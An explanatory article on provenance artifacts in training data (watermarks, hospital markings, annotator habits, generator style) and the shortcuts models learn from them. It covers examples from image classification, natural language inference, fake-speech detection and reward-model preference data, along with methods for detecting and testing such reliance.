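# Provenance artifacts in training data and the shortcuts models learn from them

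## What provenance artifacts are and when they become shortcuts

Training examples usually carry traces of where they came from, such as a photographer's name in the corner of a picture or the same few words a language model uses to open its answers. A provenance artifact is a trace that reveals an example's source but is not part of what the model should learn. The source can be a hospital, a device, a website, a dataset, a person or another model. An artifact can become a shortcut when the source correlates with the label, the answer the model has to predict, because the model can then get the label right by recognising the source.

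### The horse classifier

The best-known case concerns photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with twenty kinds of object to recognise. The older one, a Fisher vector classifier, computes a statistical summary of small image patches and feeds it to a linear model. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

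The Fisher vector classifier and the network did almost equally well on horses, with average precisions of 80.45 and 81.60 percent. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't. The Fisher vector classifier's horse score looks odd in hindsight, because the classifier scored only 42 percent on dogs, 48 on cows and 50 on sheep, and trailed the network by an average of 12 points across all twenty classes.

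*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) first reported the explanation, using heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards from a classifier's output score, dividing it among the inputs until every pixel has a share. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues found similar tags on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Many of the others showed riding competitions, where hurdles gave the classifier another cue that was not a horse.

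They then removed the tag from the pictures. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier's prediction changed to "horse".

The edits are better evidence than the heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on cat and dog pictures with and without watermarks and found that five popular heatmap methods highlighted a watermark even in models trained without them. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the importance the methods gave to that area, while the watermark's correlation with the label in training explained at most 3 percent. The tests included relevance propagation with the settings used in the horse study. The highlighted corner was therefore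 a good reason to suspect the tag, but only the edits showed that the classifier relied on it.

The benchmark's test score did not reveal the shortcut, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags on the same kind of picture. Reading the tag improved the score in testing just as it had in training, and nobody noticed the tags for almost a decade.

### What counts as a shortcut

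Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave this failure its usual name in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Such a rule works on the training data and the usual test set, but fails when the accidental correlation behind it changes. An ordinary overfitted rule, by contrast, fits the training examples but already fails on new examples of the same kind.

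Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a network that has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. A standard fully connected network learned to use the position. When they moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

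An older name for the same thing is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. Hans stopped tapping when he saw small changes in posture and expression. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that machine-learning researchers seldom formalise the term and that it matches the definition of a shortcut.

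Many shortcuts have nothing to do with provenance. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them is using a shortcut, but the grass doesn't indicate who took the photograph. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that the neural network in the horse study also used a shortcut of this kind. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which the training procedure had added to make the pictures square and which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Conversely, a provenance artifact can be harmless. A copyright tag that appeared equally often on pictures of horses, cars and sofas would not have helped the classifier distinguish them.

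### Three conditions for harm

A provenance artifact can become a shortcut when a model can recognise the source from the input, the source correlates with the label, and the source is easier to learn than the feature the task calls for.

Recognition is often the easiest of these conditions to satisfy, and whether people can see an artifact is a poor guide to whether a model can detect it. Geirhos and colleagues point to high-frequency image patterns that networks use readily but people can hardly see.

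*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that networks learn a shortcut more easily when it correlates more strongly with the true label in the training data.

Models can favour a feature that is easy to learn over one that predicts the label better. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call a feature predictive if it reliably indicates the label and available if a model can easily extract it from the input. In their artificial datasets, one feature indicated the right label 90 percent of the time and a second did so 85 percent of the time, but they amplified the second 64-fold in the input. Networks relied on the second feature more than an optimal classifier would. This bias grew with network depth and was nearly absent in linear models. It also appeared in simple pictures, where a standard image network favoured the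 colour of a large circle over the colour of a smaller square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved something similar for a two-layer network. Each example is a row of plus and minus ones. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither predicts it alone, while a third entry agrees with the label on its own in nearly every example. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. If the exceptions are rare enough, it ends up right on almost all the examples that follow the correlation and wrong on almost all the exceptions, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule if the third entry were noise. They also give preliminary evidence that, with a fixed share of exceptions, the network eventually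 learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut too. The network is small and the task artificial, so the result may not carry over to large models, but it suggests that a modest number of examples that break the correlation can help a lot.

How fast a network learns a feature does not fully determine how much that feature influences its predictions. In one test on bird photographs in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, the network at first learned the background more slowly than the true label. The background still influenced its test predictions more than a cruder rule that the network had learned faster.

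How easy an artifact is to learn also depends on the model, which is why the same horse pictures misled one classifier and not the other. Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons. The Fisher vector method divides each picture into regions and describes each region separately, so a tag that always sits in the same corner gets its own set of numbers for the linear model to weigh. The network had already learned what horse-like animals look like from ImageNet categories such as zebra and sorrel, so the tag added little to its ability to recognise horses.

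### Why a random split hides the problem

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the dataset, train on one part and test on the rest. Shuffling makes the two parts alike, including in their accidental correlations. If 80 percent of the dog pictures in the whole dataset have a watermark, then about 80 percent have one in each part. The test score correctly estimates how well the model will do on more data from the same sources in the same proportions, but it does not show which rule the model used. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because it only makes the two parts more alike.

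Clark and colleagues measured the effect by training classifiers on 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures, with a translucent watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. They reported AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture, multiplied by 100, so guessing scores 50. Models trained on this set scored 92.3 on test pictures with the same imbalance, but 79.0 on test pictures where half of each class had the watermark. Models trained on a balanced version scored about 89 on both test sets.

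Anyone who compared the two kinds of model on the imbalanced test set would have chosen the worse one, because the shortcut had raised its score.

A test can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the correlation the shortcut relies on. One way to do this is a held-out-source test, which evaluates the model on sources that were not in its training data.

### Where the artifacts come from

Artifacts enter at different stages of collection, and the stage usually decides who still has a record of the source.

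| Kind of artifact | Typical form | Stage at which it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | A photographer's tag in the corner of a picture | Publication, before anyone builds a dataset |
| Hidden watermark | A faint signal in an image or audio recording | Generation or publication |
| Scanner and hospital markings | A metal token or printed letters on an X-ray | Recording |
| Web formatting | Leftover menus, markup or headings | Scraping and text extraction |
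| Annotator habits | Favourite words, or a liking for long answers | Writing and labelling |
| Template phrases | The same opening sentence in every answer from one script | Assembly of the dataset |
| Generator style | A model's typical length, layout and turns of phrase | Sampling answers from models |

An annotator is a person who writes or labels training examples, and a generator is the language model that wrote a given answer. The last three rows matter most for data that teaches language models which answers people prefer.

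### Reward models and preference data

After its initial training, a language model can continue a text but has no particular tendency to give helpful answers. Developers correct this partly with preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks come from human raters, who compare or score answers, or from another AI model. "Chosen" means only better than the other answer. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be right or both wrong.

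A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any answer a single number that stands for its quality. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the number. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, r is the score, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes the difference in rewards as the log odds that a human labeler will prefer one answer to the other. Training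 adjusts the reward model to make the choices recorded in the dataset as probable as possible.

The reward model r takes only the prompt and the answer as inputs, not who wrote the answer, who rated it or which dataset it came from. If those things influenced the raters' choices, or were merely correlated with them, the model can learn the relationship only through traces in the text. If such a trace is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, raising the score of every answer that contains it lowers the training error, whether or not the trace has anything to do with quality. A trace that adds the same amount to both answers' scores in a pair cancels out, so the concern is pairs whose answers come from different sources.

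Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train a language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then have it write pairs of answers, collect preferences between them and fit the reward model. Finally, they train the language model by trial and error to write answers with high scores, subtracting a penalty from the score when the model drifts too far from where it started. They use the penalty partly because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on.

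The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that an answer can be scored by how much more probable it is under the current model than under the starting model. Training uses this score in the Bradley-Terry formula to directly raise the probability of chosen answers and lower that of rejected ones. The artifact remains because DPO learns from the same pairs, so the model can learn directly to write a phrase that happens to accompany the chosen answers.

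### Sources that carry real information

A link between source and label can reflect a real difference, such as one hospital treating sicker patients than another. Suppose that 30 percent of the chest X-rays at one hospital show pneumonia and 3 percent at another, and that a certain shadow is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. A patient with the shadow then has a 68 percent chance of having pneumonia at the first hospital and a 13 percent chance at the second. A doctor who knew both hospitals would take this difference into account, and it isn't a mistake for a model to do the same. When two features are correlated, some reliance on the second is optimal, so Hermann and colleagues count only the reliance beyond that amount as bias.

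A model that relies on provenance artifacts can fail on data from new sources. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Even at the hospitals in its training data, the rate doesn't help tell which of two patients in the same ward has pneumonia.

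*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but carries none during deployment. Whether the hospital is a spurious feature therefore depends on where the model will be used. The source remains informative if the model stays in the same hospitals and they keep admitting the same kinds of patient, but the token on the film may mean nothing if the model moves elsewhere. The same question arises with preference data when one generator writes better answers than another. A reward model that learns to recognise the better generator's style will often be right, until that generator makes a mistake or a weaker one copies the style.

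### The order of work

The conditions for harm suggest checking the data first, before training the main model. A source classifier, which predicts the source of each example, shows whether the source is recognisable. A source-only baseline, the score from predicting the label using only the source, shows how much a model could gain from recognising it.

Neither result proves that a trained model uses the source, so the model needs its own tests. One is the held-out-source test. Another is the paired edit, which uses two versions of one example that differ only in the artifact, as with the sports car and the tag. It makes sense to choose a remedy only after testing, because a model may not use a trace that is in the data, just as the neural network did not use the horse tag.

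After an artifact is removed, the same tests have to be run again. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to favor men. Removing applicants' names did not fix this, because the model could still infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

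## Measuring the data before training: can the source be recognised, and does it predict the label?

### The source classifier

Training a source classifier takes a record of where each example came from, such as the hospital, the website or the annotator.

The test for whether a source can be recognised starts with the same number of examples from each source. Guessing then scores 50 percent with two sources and 33.3 percent with three, whereas in an unbalanced set a classifier can do well by always predicting the largest source. When the examples are split into training and test sets, near-duplicates need to stay in the same set, such as frames of one video, scans of one patient or copies of one photograph. If both sets contain scans of the same patient, the classifier can recognise the patient and recall the hospital without learning anything about that hospital's scans in general.

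After training, the next step is to compare the classifier's test accuracy with guessing. With three balanced sources and 1,000 test examples, random guessing rarely scores more than 3 points from 33.3 percent, so even 40 percent accuracy means that the sources differ in some way the classifier can detect.

The last step is to run a control by dividing one dataset at random into as many parts as there are sources and training again with each part treated as a source. The parts have no real source differences, so test accuracy should stay at chance, and anything higher points to a fault in the procedure. It helps to assign whole patients or videos to the parts, not single scans or frames, because accuracy will then also rise above chance if one patient's scans are in both the training and test sets.

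Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced this kind of test in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* as a game called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 training images from each of twelve collections used in object recognition, computed simple summaries of each image, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail, and trained a linear classifier to identify the collection. The best version was right on 39 percent of new images, against 8 percent for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images. On crops that showed only a car, the classifier identified which of five collections the image came from 61 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing.

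Those collections were small and had different purposes. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with six much larger ones, most of them meant to cover the visual world broadly. The main test used YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC (captioned images from across the internet) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). They trained a standard image network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It classified 84.7 percent of the test images correctly.

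Accuracy ranged from 62.8 to 92.7 percent across all twenty ways of choosing three of the six collections. The trio with the lowest score included DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl. With all six collections at once, the network scored 69.2 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing.

Even a network with 7,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than the standard one, scored 72.4 percent on the main test. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4 percent, although they could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked. Inspecting a sample by eye is therefore a poor substitute for training a classifier.

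For their control, Liu and He drew three random subsets from YFCC alone. With few enough images, the network memorised which image belonged to which subset and scored 100 percent on the training data, but only about 33 percent on new images. With 100,000 images per subset, it could not learn the training data. On the real collections, more training images raised the test score from 72.4 percent with 10,000 per collection to 84.7 percent with a million. The network had evidently found patterns that many images in a collection share.

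A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. When Liu and He used 10,000 images per collection and left out data augmentation (random crops and other alterations that add variety to a small training set), the network scored only 43.2 percent on the same three collections. Someone with a small dataset could easily conclude that its sources are almost indistinguishable, and then train a larger model that tells them apart. The source classifier should be at least as capable as the model that will be trained on the data, and train on as much of it.

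The same procedure works for scraped text, for answers from different language models and for the writing of individual annotators.

### Why a recognisable source may have no artifact

A high score shows that the sources differ, but the difference may be in content. Torralba and Efros attributed much of their result to the collections' different goals. Some held city scenes and others landscapes, and some held whole scenes and others single objects. Even among their car crops, one collection had mostly side views and another had many racing cars. A side view of a car is not a provenance artifact in the way a copyright tag is, although a lack of other views can still harm a model.

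To find out what their network had used, Liu and He damaged the images before training. Blurring, added noise or colour changes should destroy faint traces of image compression, yet accuracy stayed between 75 and 81 percent. They concluded that such traces were not the main factor.

Saleknia and Sabokrou dispute this in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). They noticed that the three collections contain pictures of different original sizes. Image networks usually need a fixed input size, so the software resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. Blurring the pictures or adding noise may not remove these traces.

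Their cleanest test showed that three networks they had trained to tell the collections apart used image size. They gave the networks 1,000 artificial textures with no recognisable content, each 100 by 100 pixels. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp, where pictures of that size are common. When the textures measured 640 by 640, the networks most often chose CC, for about half of the textures.

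Their other evidence separates resizing traces from picture content less clearly. Shrinking every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual size cut accuracy from 84 to 87 percent down to 68 to 72 percent, but it also removed fine detail that belongs to the content. They also trained networks on only the difference between each picture and a copy resized to 224 by 224 and back. These networks scored 88 to 89 percent, but the difference images contain the edges of objects as well as resizing traces.

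Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had already measured how well a classifier can identify an image's source from edges alone. They converted the pictures from the same three collections into simpler forms and trained a new source classifier on each form.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (guessing scores 33.3) |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
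| Object outlines | 73.2% |
| Map of object types, such as sky or wall | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the picture | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Average colour of the whole picture | 48.5% |

The captions are the strongest evidence that the datasets differ in content, because a caption written by an image-captioning model retains almost nothing about how software resized the photograph. Zeng and colleagues found that YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people and DataComp has many digital graphics.

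Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the collections barely differ in content, because an algorithm that grouped the pictures by content, without using the collection names, matched the collections only 47 percent of the time. That test is too weak to support the conclusion, because grouping finds the broadest divisions among pictures, such as people and landscapes, and two collections can differ in content by containing both in different proportions. A linear classifier that used the same description of each picture, but was trained on the collection names, scored 66.9 percent.

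The three collections therefore differ in both content and processing, and the 84.7 percent does not show how much each contributes. Finding out requires varying the input, as these researchers did. Captions give a classifier little except content to use, while blank textures and empty corners mostly limit it to artifacts.

### The source-only baseline

The source-only baseline scores each example by the share of positive labels among training examples from the same source. It needs no images, audio or text.

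Suppose two hospitals each send 1,000 images, one per patient. The illness rate is 40 percent among hospital A's patients and 5 percent among hospital B's.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 600 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 950 |

The usual measure is the AUC, which is the AUROC from the watermark experiment expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. Here it is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half.

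The baseline gives every patient at A a score of 0.40 and every patient at B a score of 0.05. Hospital A has 400 of the 450 ill patients, or 0.889, and 600 of the 1,550 healthy ones, or 0.387. Now draw one ill and one healthy patient at random. In 54.5 percent of such pairs the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, so the baseline ranks them correctly. In 4.3 percent the hospitals are the other way round and the baseline is wrong. In the remaining 41.2 percent both patients come from the same hospital and tie. Adding the correct pairs to half the ties gives about 0.75, which a shorter formula also gives:

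$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.889 - 0.387) \approx 0.75$$

Within either hospital, every pair ties, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. A model could therefore reach 0.75 on the pooled images without helping a doctor at A decide which of two patients to examine first. If a trained model later scores 0.80 on the pooled images, that score should be compared with 0.75. Its AUC within each hospital shows how well it separates ill patients from healthy ones.

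Accuracy would not have shown that the hospital predicts the label. Most patients at both hospitals are healthy, so the best guess is "healthy" for everyone, whether or not the hospital is known. That guess is right for 77.5 percent of patients. The AUC does show the link because it depends on how the model ranks patients rather than on a single cut-off.

In the same example, a source classifier could identify the right hospital 67.5 percent of the time even if the images contained no artifact. It would only need to detect the illness perfectly and predict "A" for every ill patient and "B" for every healthy one. Researchers can rule this out by training and testing the source classifier on healthy patients only, or by first giving each hospital the same share of ill patients.

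With hundreds of small sources, the baseline needs to be tested on held-out examples. If an annotator labelled only three examples, all positive, the annotator's identity seems to predict the label perfectly when those same examples are used both to calculate the share of positive labels and to test the prediction. This apparent advantage may vanish on new examples.

### Predicting the label from part of the input

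Both measurements need a record of each example's source, which is often missing. Partial-input tests need only the examples and their labels. In these tests, researchers train a model to predict the label from a part of the input that should not be enough to determine it, such as the corner of a picture or one sentence from a pair. If the model succeeds, something in that part correlates with the label, and the next step is to find out what it is and where it came from.

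The standard example comes from natural language inference, where a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Since every premise gets all three, the label should be hard to predict from either sentence alone.

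Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words, using the hypotheses without the premises. Its accuracy on SNLI was 67.0 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, its accuracy was 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label.

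The workers' habits explain the result. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation such as "nobody" or "never". To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or cause that the premise did not mention, and to write an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length also predicted the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least twelve words or punctuation marks were neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with a sample entailment about animals outdoors.

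Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test sets into easy examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. They tested three full models, which were given both sentences, and the best scored 93.4 percent on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. They took the gap as evidence that full models rely heavily on the artifacts. The gap fits that explanation, but an example can also be hard for a word-counting classifier because its wording is unusual, and that may lower a full model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the artifacts.

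Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the models write similarly to one another and differently from the crowd workers.

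Images allow a similar test. In *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), a network classified photographs of faces from only a 20-by-20-pixel square in the top left corner. Its accuracy was far above chance, even though the square did not show a face.

Speech provides an even simpler case, where the partial input is a single number, the length of the silence in a recording. Developers use the ASVspoof 2019 dataset to train and compare detectors of fake speech. It contains genuine recordings of people and fake ones made by speech software. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end. Developers of speech software usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the software produces little of it.

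A small network trained only on the length of each recording's opening silence reached an equal error rate of 15.1 percent, where guessing gives 50. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold where a detector misclassifies the same share of genuine recordings as of fakes. At that threshold, the network is 85 percent accurate. The equal error rate is a better measure than accuracy of how much the silence reveals, because the test set has 63,882 fake recordings and 7,355 genuine ones, so a detector that always answers "fake" would be about 90 percent accurate.

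Müller and colleagues also checked whether established detectors depended on the silence. One detector's equal error rate rose from 7.35 to 35.32 percent when they trimmed the silence from only the test recordings. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, found a similar effect in a newer kind of detector built on WavLM, a speech network trained on unlabelled recordings. They trained a small classifier on each of WavLM's twelve layers. Trimming only the test recordings raised every classifier's error, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points.

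Silence can still be useful evidence. A genuine recording contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone even when nobody speaks, and Müller and colleagues think a detector may legitimately look for them, since software may fail to imitate them. They object to detectors using the length of the silence. This matters when choosing the partial input, because a test on the length alone isolates the accidental clue, while a test on the silent audio itself would mix it with a legitimate one.

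Some newer datasets undergo such checks before release. *STOPA* (2025), a collection of fake speech, examined the length of silences, peak loudness, total duration and energy of each recording, then adjusted the loudness and trimmed the silences.

For preference data, the obvious partial-input test is to have a model predict the label from the answers without their prompt. Chance accuracy is the wrong baseline for this test, because a garbled answer is bad whatever the question was. A high score is a reason to examine what the model learned from the answers, but it does not by itself show that the data contains an artifact.

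### Searching for cues that nobody suspected

All these partial-input tests began with someone suspecting a particular part of the input. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for text. A language model proposes possible artifacts, and the system tests each one statistically and then checks whether a trained classifier uses it.

The language model, GPT-4o, receives batches of examples without their labels and describes surface patterns that recur in them. It also writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, for instance whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". A second model checks that the code matches the description. Software can then run the code on every example without using a language model.

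The system then measures how strongly each pattern is linked to a label, using the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no link. A pattern must have a ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test corrected for the number of patterns tried, first in one part of the data and then in a separate part. On 5,000 examples from MultiNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the system kept the ten that scored best in the statistical tests. These included negation in the hypothesis, a high overlap of words between the two sentences, and a hypothesis much longer than its premise.

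The third stage uses paired edits. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and the second model labels the edited example without being given the expected label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label. The system counts the pattern as one the classifier uses if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

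BERT, a small language model from 2018 that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on MultiNLI, used nine of the ten patterns by this standard. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive initial training, used six. Both models learned from the same dataset, so measuring the data alone could not have predicted the difference.

The tenth pattern, a word such as "always" in the premise and one such as "never" in the hypothesis, had the strongest link, with an odds ratio of 10. A model need not use a strong correlation, but this example, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as proof, does not establish that. The pattern is so rare that the system obtained only 27 usable edits. BERT's probability fell by about 7 points on average, more than for some patterns that passed, but with so few edits the test could not distinguish this drop from chance.

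In film reviews, the system found words such as "excellent" and "awful", with average odds ratios of about 5, but removing them while keeping the review's opinion hardly changed BERT's predictions. None of the thirteen patterns the system could test passed. Such words correlate with the label because they express the opinion the model has to recognise, so a search for correlations will find them even in a sound dataset.

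Searching for whole patterns also finds things that counting single words misses. In CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that people marked as toxic or not, the ten words most closely tied to the toxicity labels were all insults. UNMASK's ten patterns included mentions of six of the eight groups that the dataset's makers track, such as Muslims and Black people, although the system had no access to the group labels.

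Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two stages on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark whose six subsets contain prompts with chosen and rejected answers. The table gives one typical finding for each subset. The last column converts their odds ratios into approximate percentages.

| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Odds ratio | With the pattern, and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | 6.4 | 82% rejected, 42% without |
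| Safety | Words of apology | 25.5 | 89% chosen, 24% without |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | 22.7 | 86% chosen, 21% without |
| Factuality | Section headings in Markdown, a simple formatting code | 2.8 | 47% chosen, 24% without |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | 2.0 | 84% rejected, 72% without |
| Precise IF (following exact instructions) | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

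Some of these are more likely to be artifacts than others. An apology often opens a refusal, and the Safety subset is supposed to reward refusing harmful requests, so the apology may be a legitimate cue, like "excellent" in a film review. The phrase in the Math subset has nothing to do with whether a solution is correct. It looks like a habitual opening from one generator or prompt template, though the run did not check which model wrote which answer. Long answers with many bullet points tend to be rejected in Focus, while headings tend to appear in chosen answers in Factuality, so a reward model that consistently rewards or penalizes formatting would do better on one subset and worse on the other.

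This run had no reward model to test, so it could not include paired edits or show that any reward model uses these patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the empty result for Precise IF is ambiguous, because the subset may have no surface cues or may have cues that the system cannot express as code.

That second possibility matters for provenance because a short true-or-false test cannot capture topic, tone or general style, and a generator's style may consist of many slight preferences, each too weak to pass a threshold alone. A source classifier can combine these preferences without anyone having to name them, provided the dataset records which model wrote each answer.

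## Testing whether a trained model relies on the artifact

A trained model may not use the source even when the source is recognisable and predicts the label. The real feature may be easier to learn, or the model may detect the source without its answers depending on it. Researchers commonly use four tests to check whether a model relies on the source.

| Test | What researchers do | What it can establish |
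|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Train a linear classifier to predict the source from the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output | The activations contain information about the source |
| Attribution map | Score each part of an input by its importance to the output | Which artifacts are worth testing |
| Held-out-source test | Measure performance on sources that contributed nothing to training | How well the model works on those sources |
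| Paired edit | Compare the outputs for two versions of one example that differ only in the artifact | Whether the artifact changes the output |

### Linear probes

A linear probe is like a source classifier, but it predicts the source from the model's activations instead of the raw input. High accuracy means information about the source is still present at that point in the network, but later layers may not use it.

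Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that a network may not use information that a probe can recover from its activations. They studied an image network trained to count black squares and rectangles, which divides a picture into patches and computes separate activations for each. In the last layers, a probe could recover the total count from a single object's patch with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations with those from a picture with a different count didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although the probe recovered the count poorly there.

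The probe that predicts a property best can fail to identify the direction the model relies on. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes to the language model Llama-2-7B to predict people's birth years from their names. Each probe defines a direction in the model's activation space. They replaced one person's value along that direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's. With the probe that fitted the birth years most closely, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no substitution. A probe with a penalty on large weights fitted the years less well but reduced the error to 7.1.

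A failed probe does not rule out reliance on the artifact either. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover. None of this work concerned provenance, but the same limits should apply. If a probe does recover the source, testing whether the model relies on it still requires changing the activations or the input and checking whether the output changes.

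### Attribution maps

The heatmaps in the horse study were attribution maps. Such maps are unreliable proof that a model relies on an artifact, mainly because they highlight a watermark whether or not the model learned to use it, as Clark and colleagues found. Pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average importance.

Clark and colleagues also stored the same pictures with high values for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The classifiers' accuracy barely changed, but three of the five methods now mostly gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. They conclude that the maps mainly reflect visually prominent features, such as brightness and sharp edges. They used one type of network and the methods' default settings, so other combinations may work better.

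Maps are more useful when someone already suspects a visible artifact. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When a picture contained the tag, the maps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for models that did not rely on it. The maps could not reliably reveal the blur.

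In the same study, 200 people judged whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw heatmaps gave the classifiers that relied on an artifact a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible artifacts. People who saw only the predictions gave them a median of 4. The heatmaps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject a faulty model.

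A saliency map also can't highlight an artifact that is missing from the image, even when the model is responding to its absence. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier whose training pictures contained an artificial patch that served as a shortcut. The paper reports that when the classifier mislabeled a sheep without the patch, the popular method Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep.

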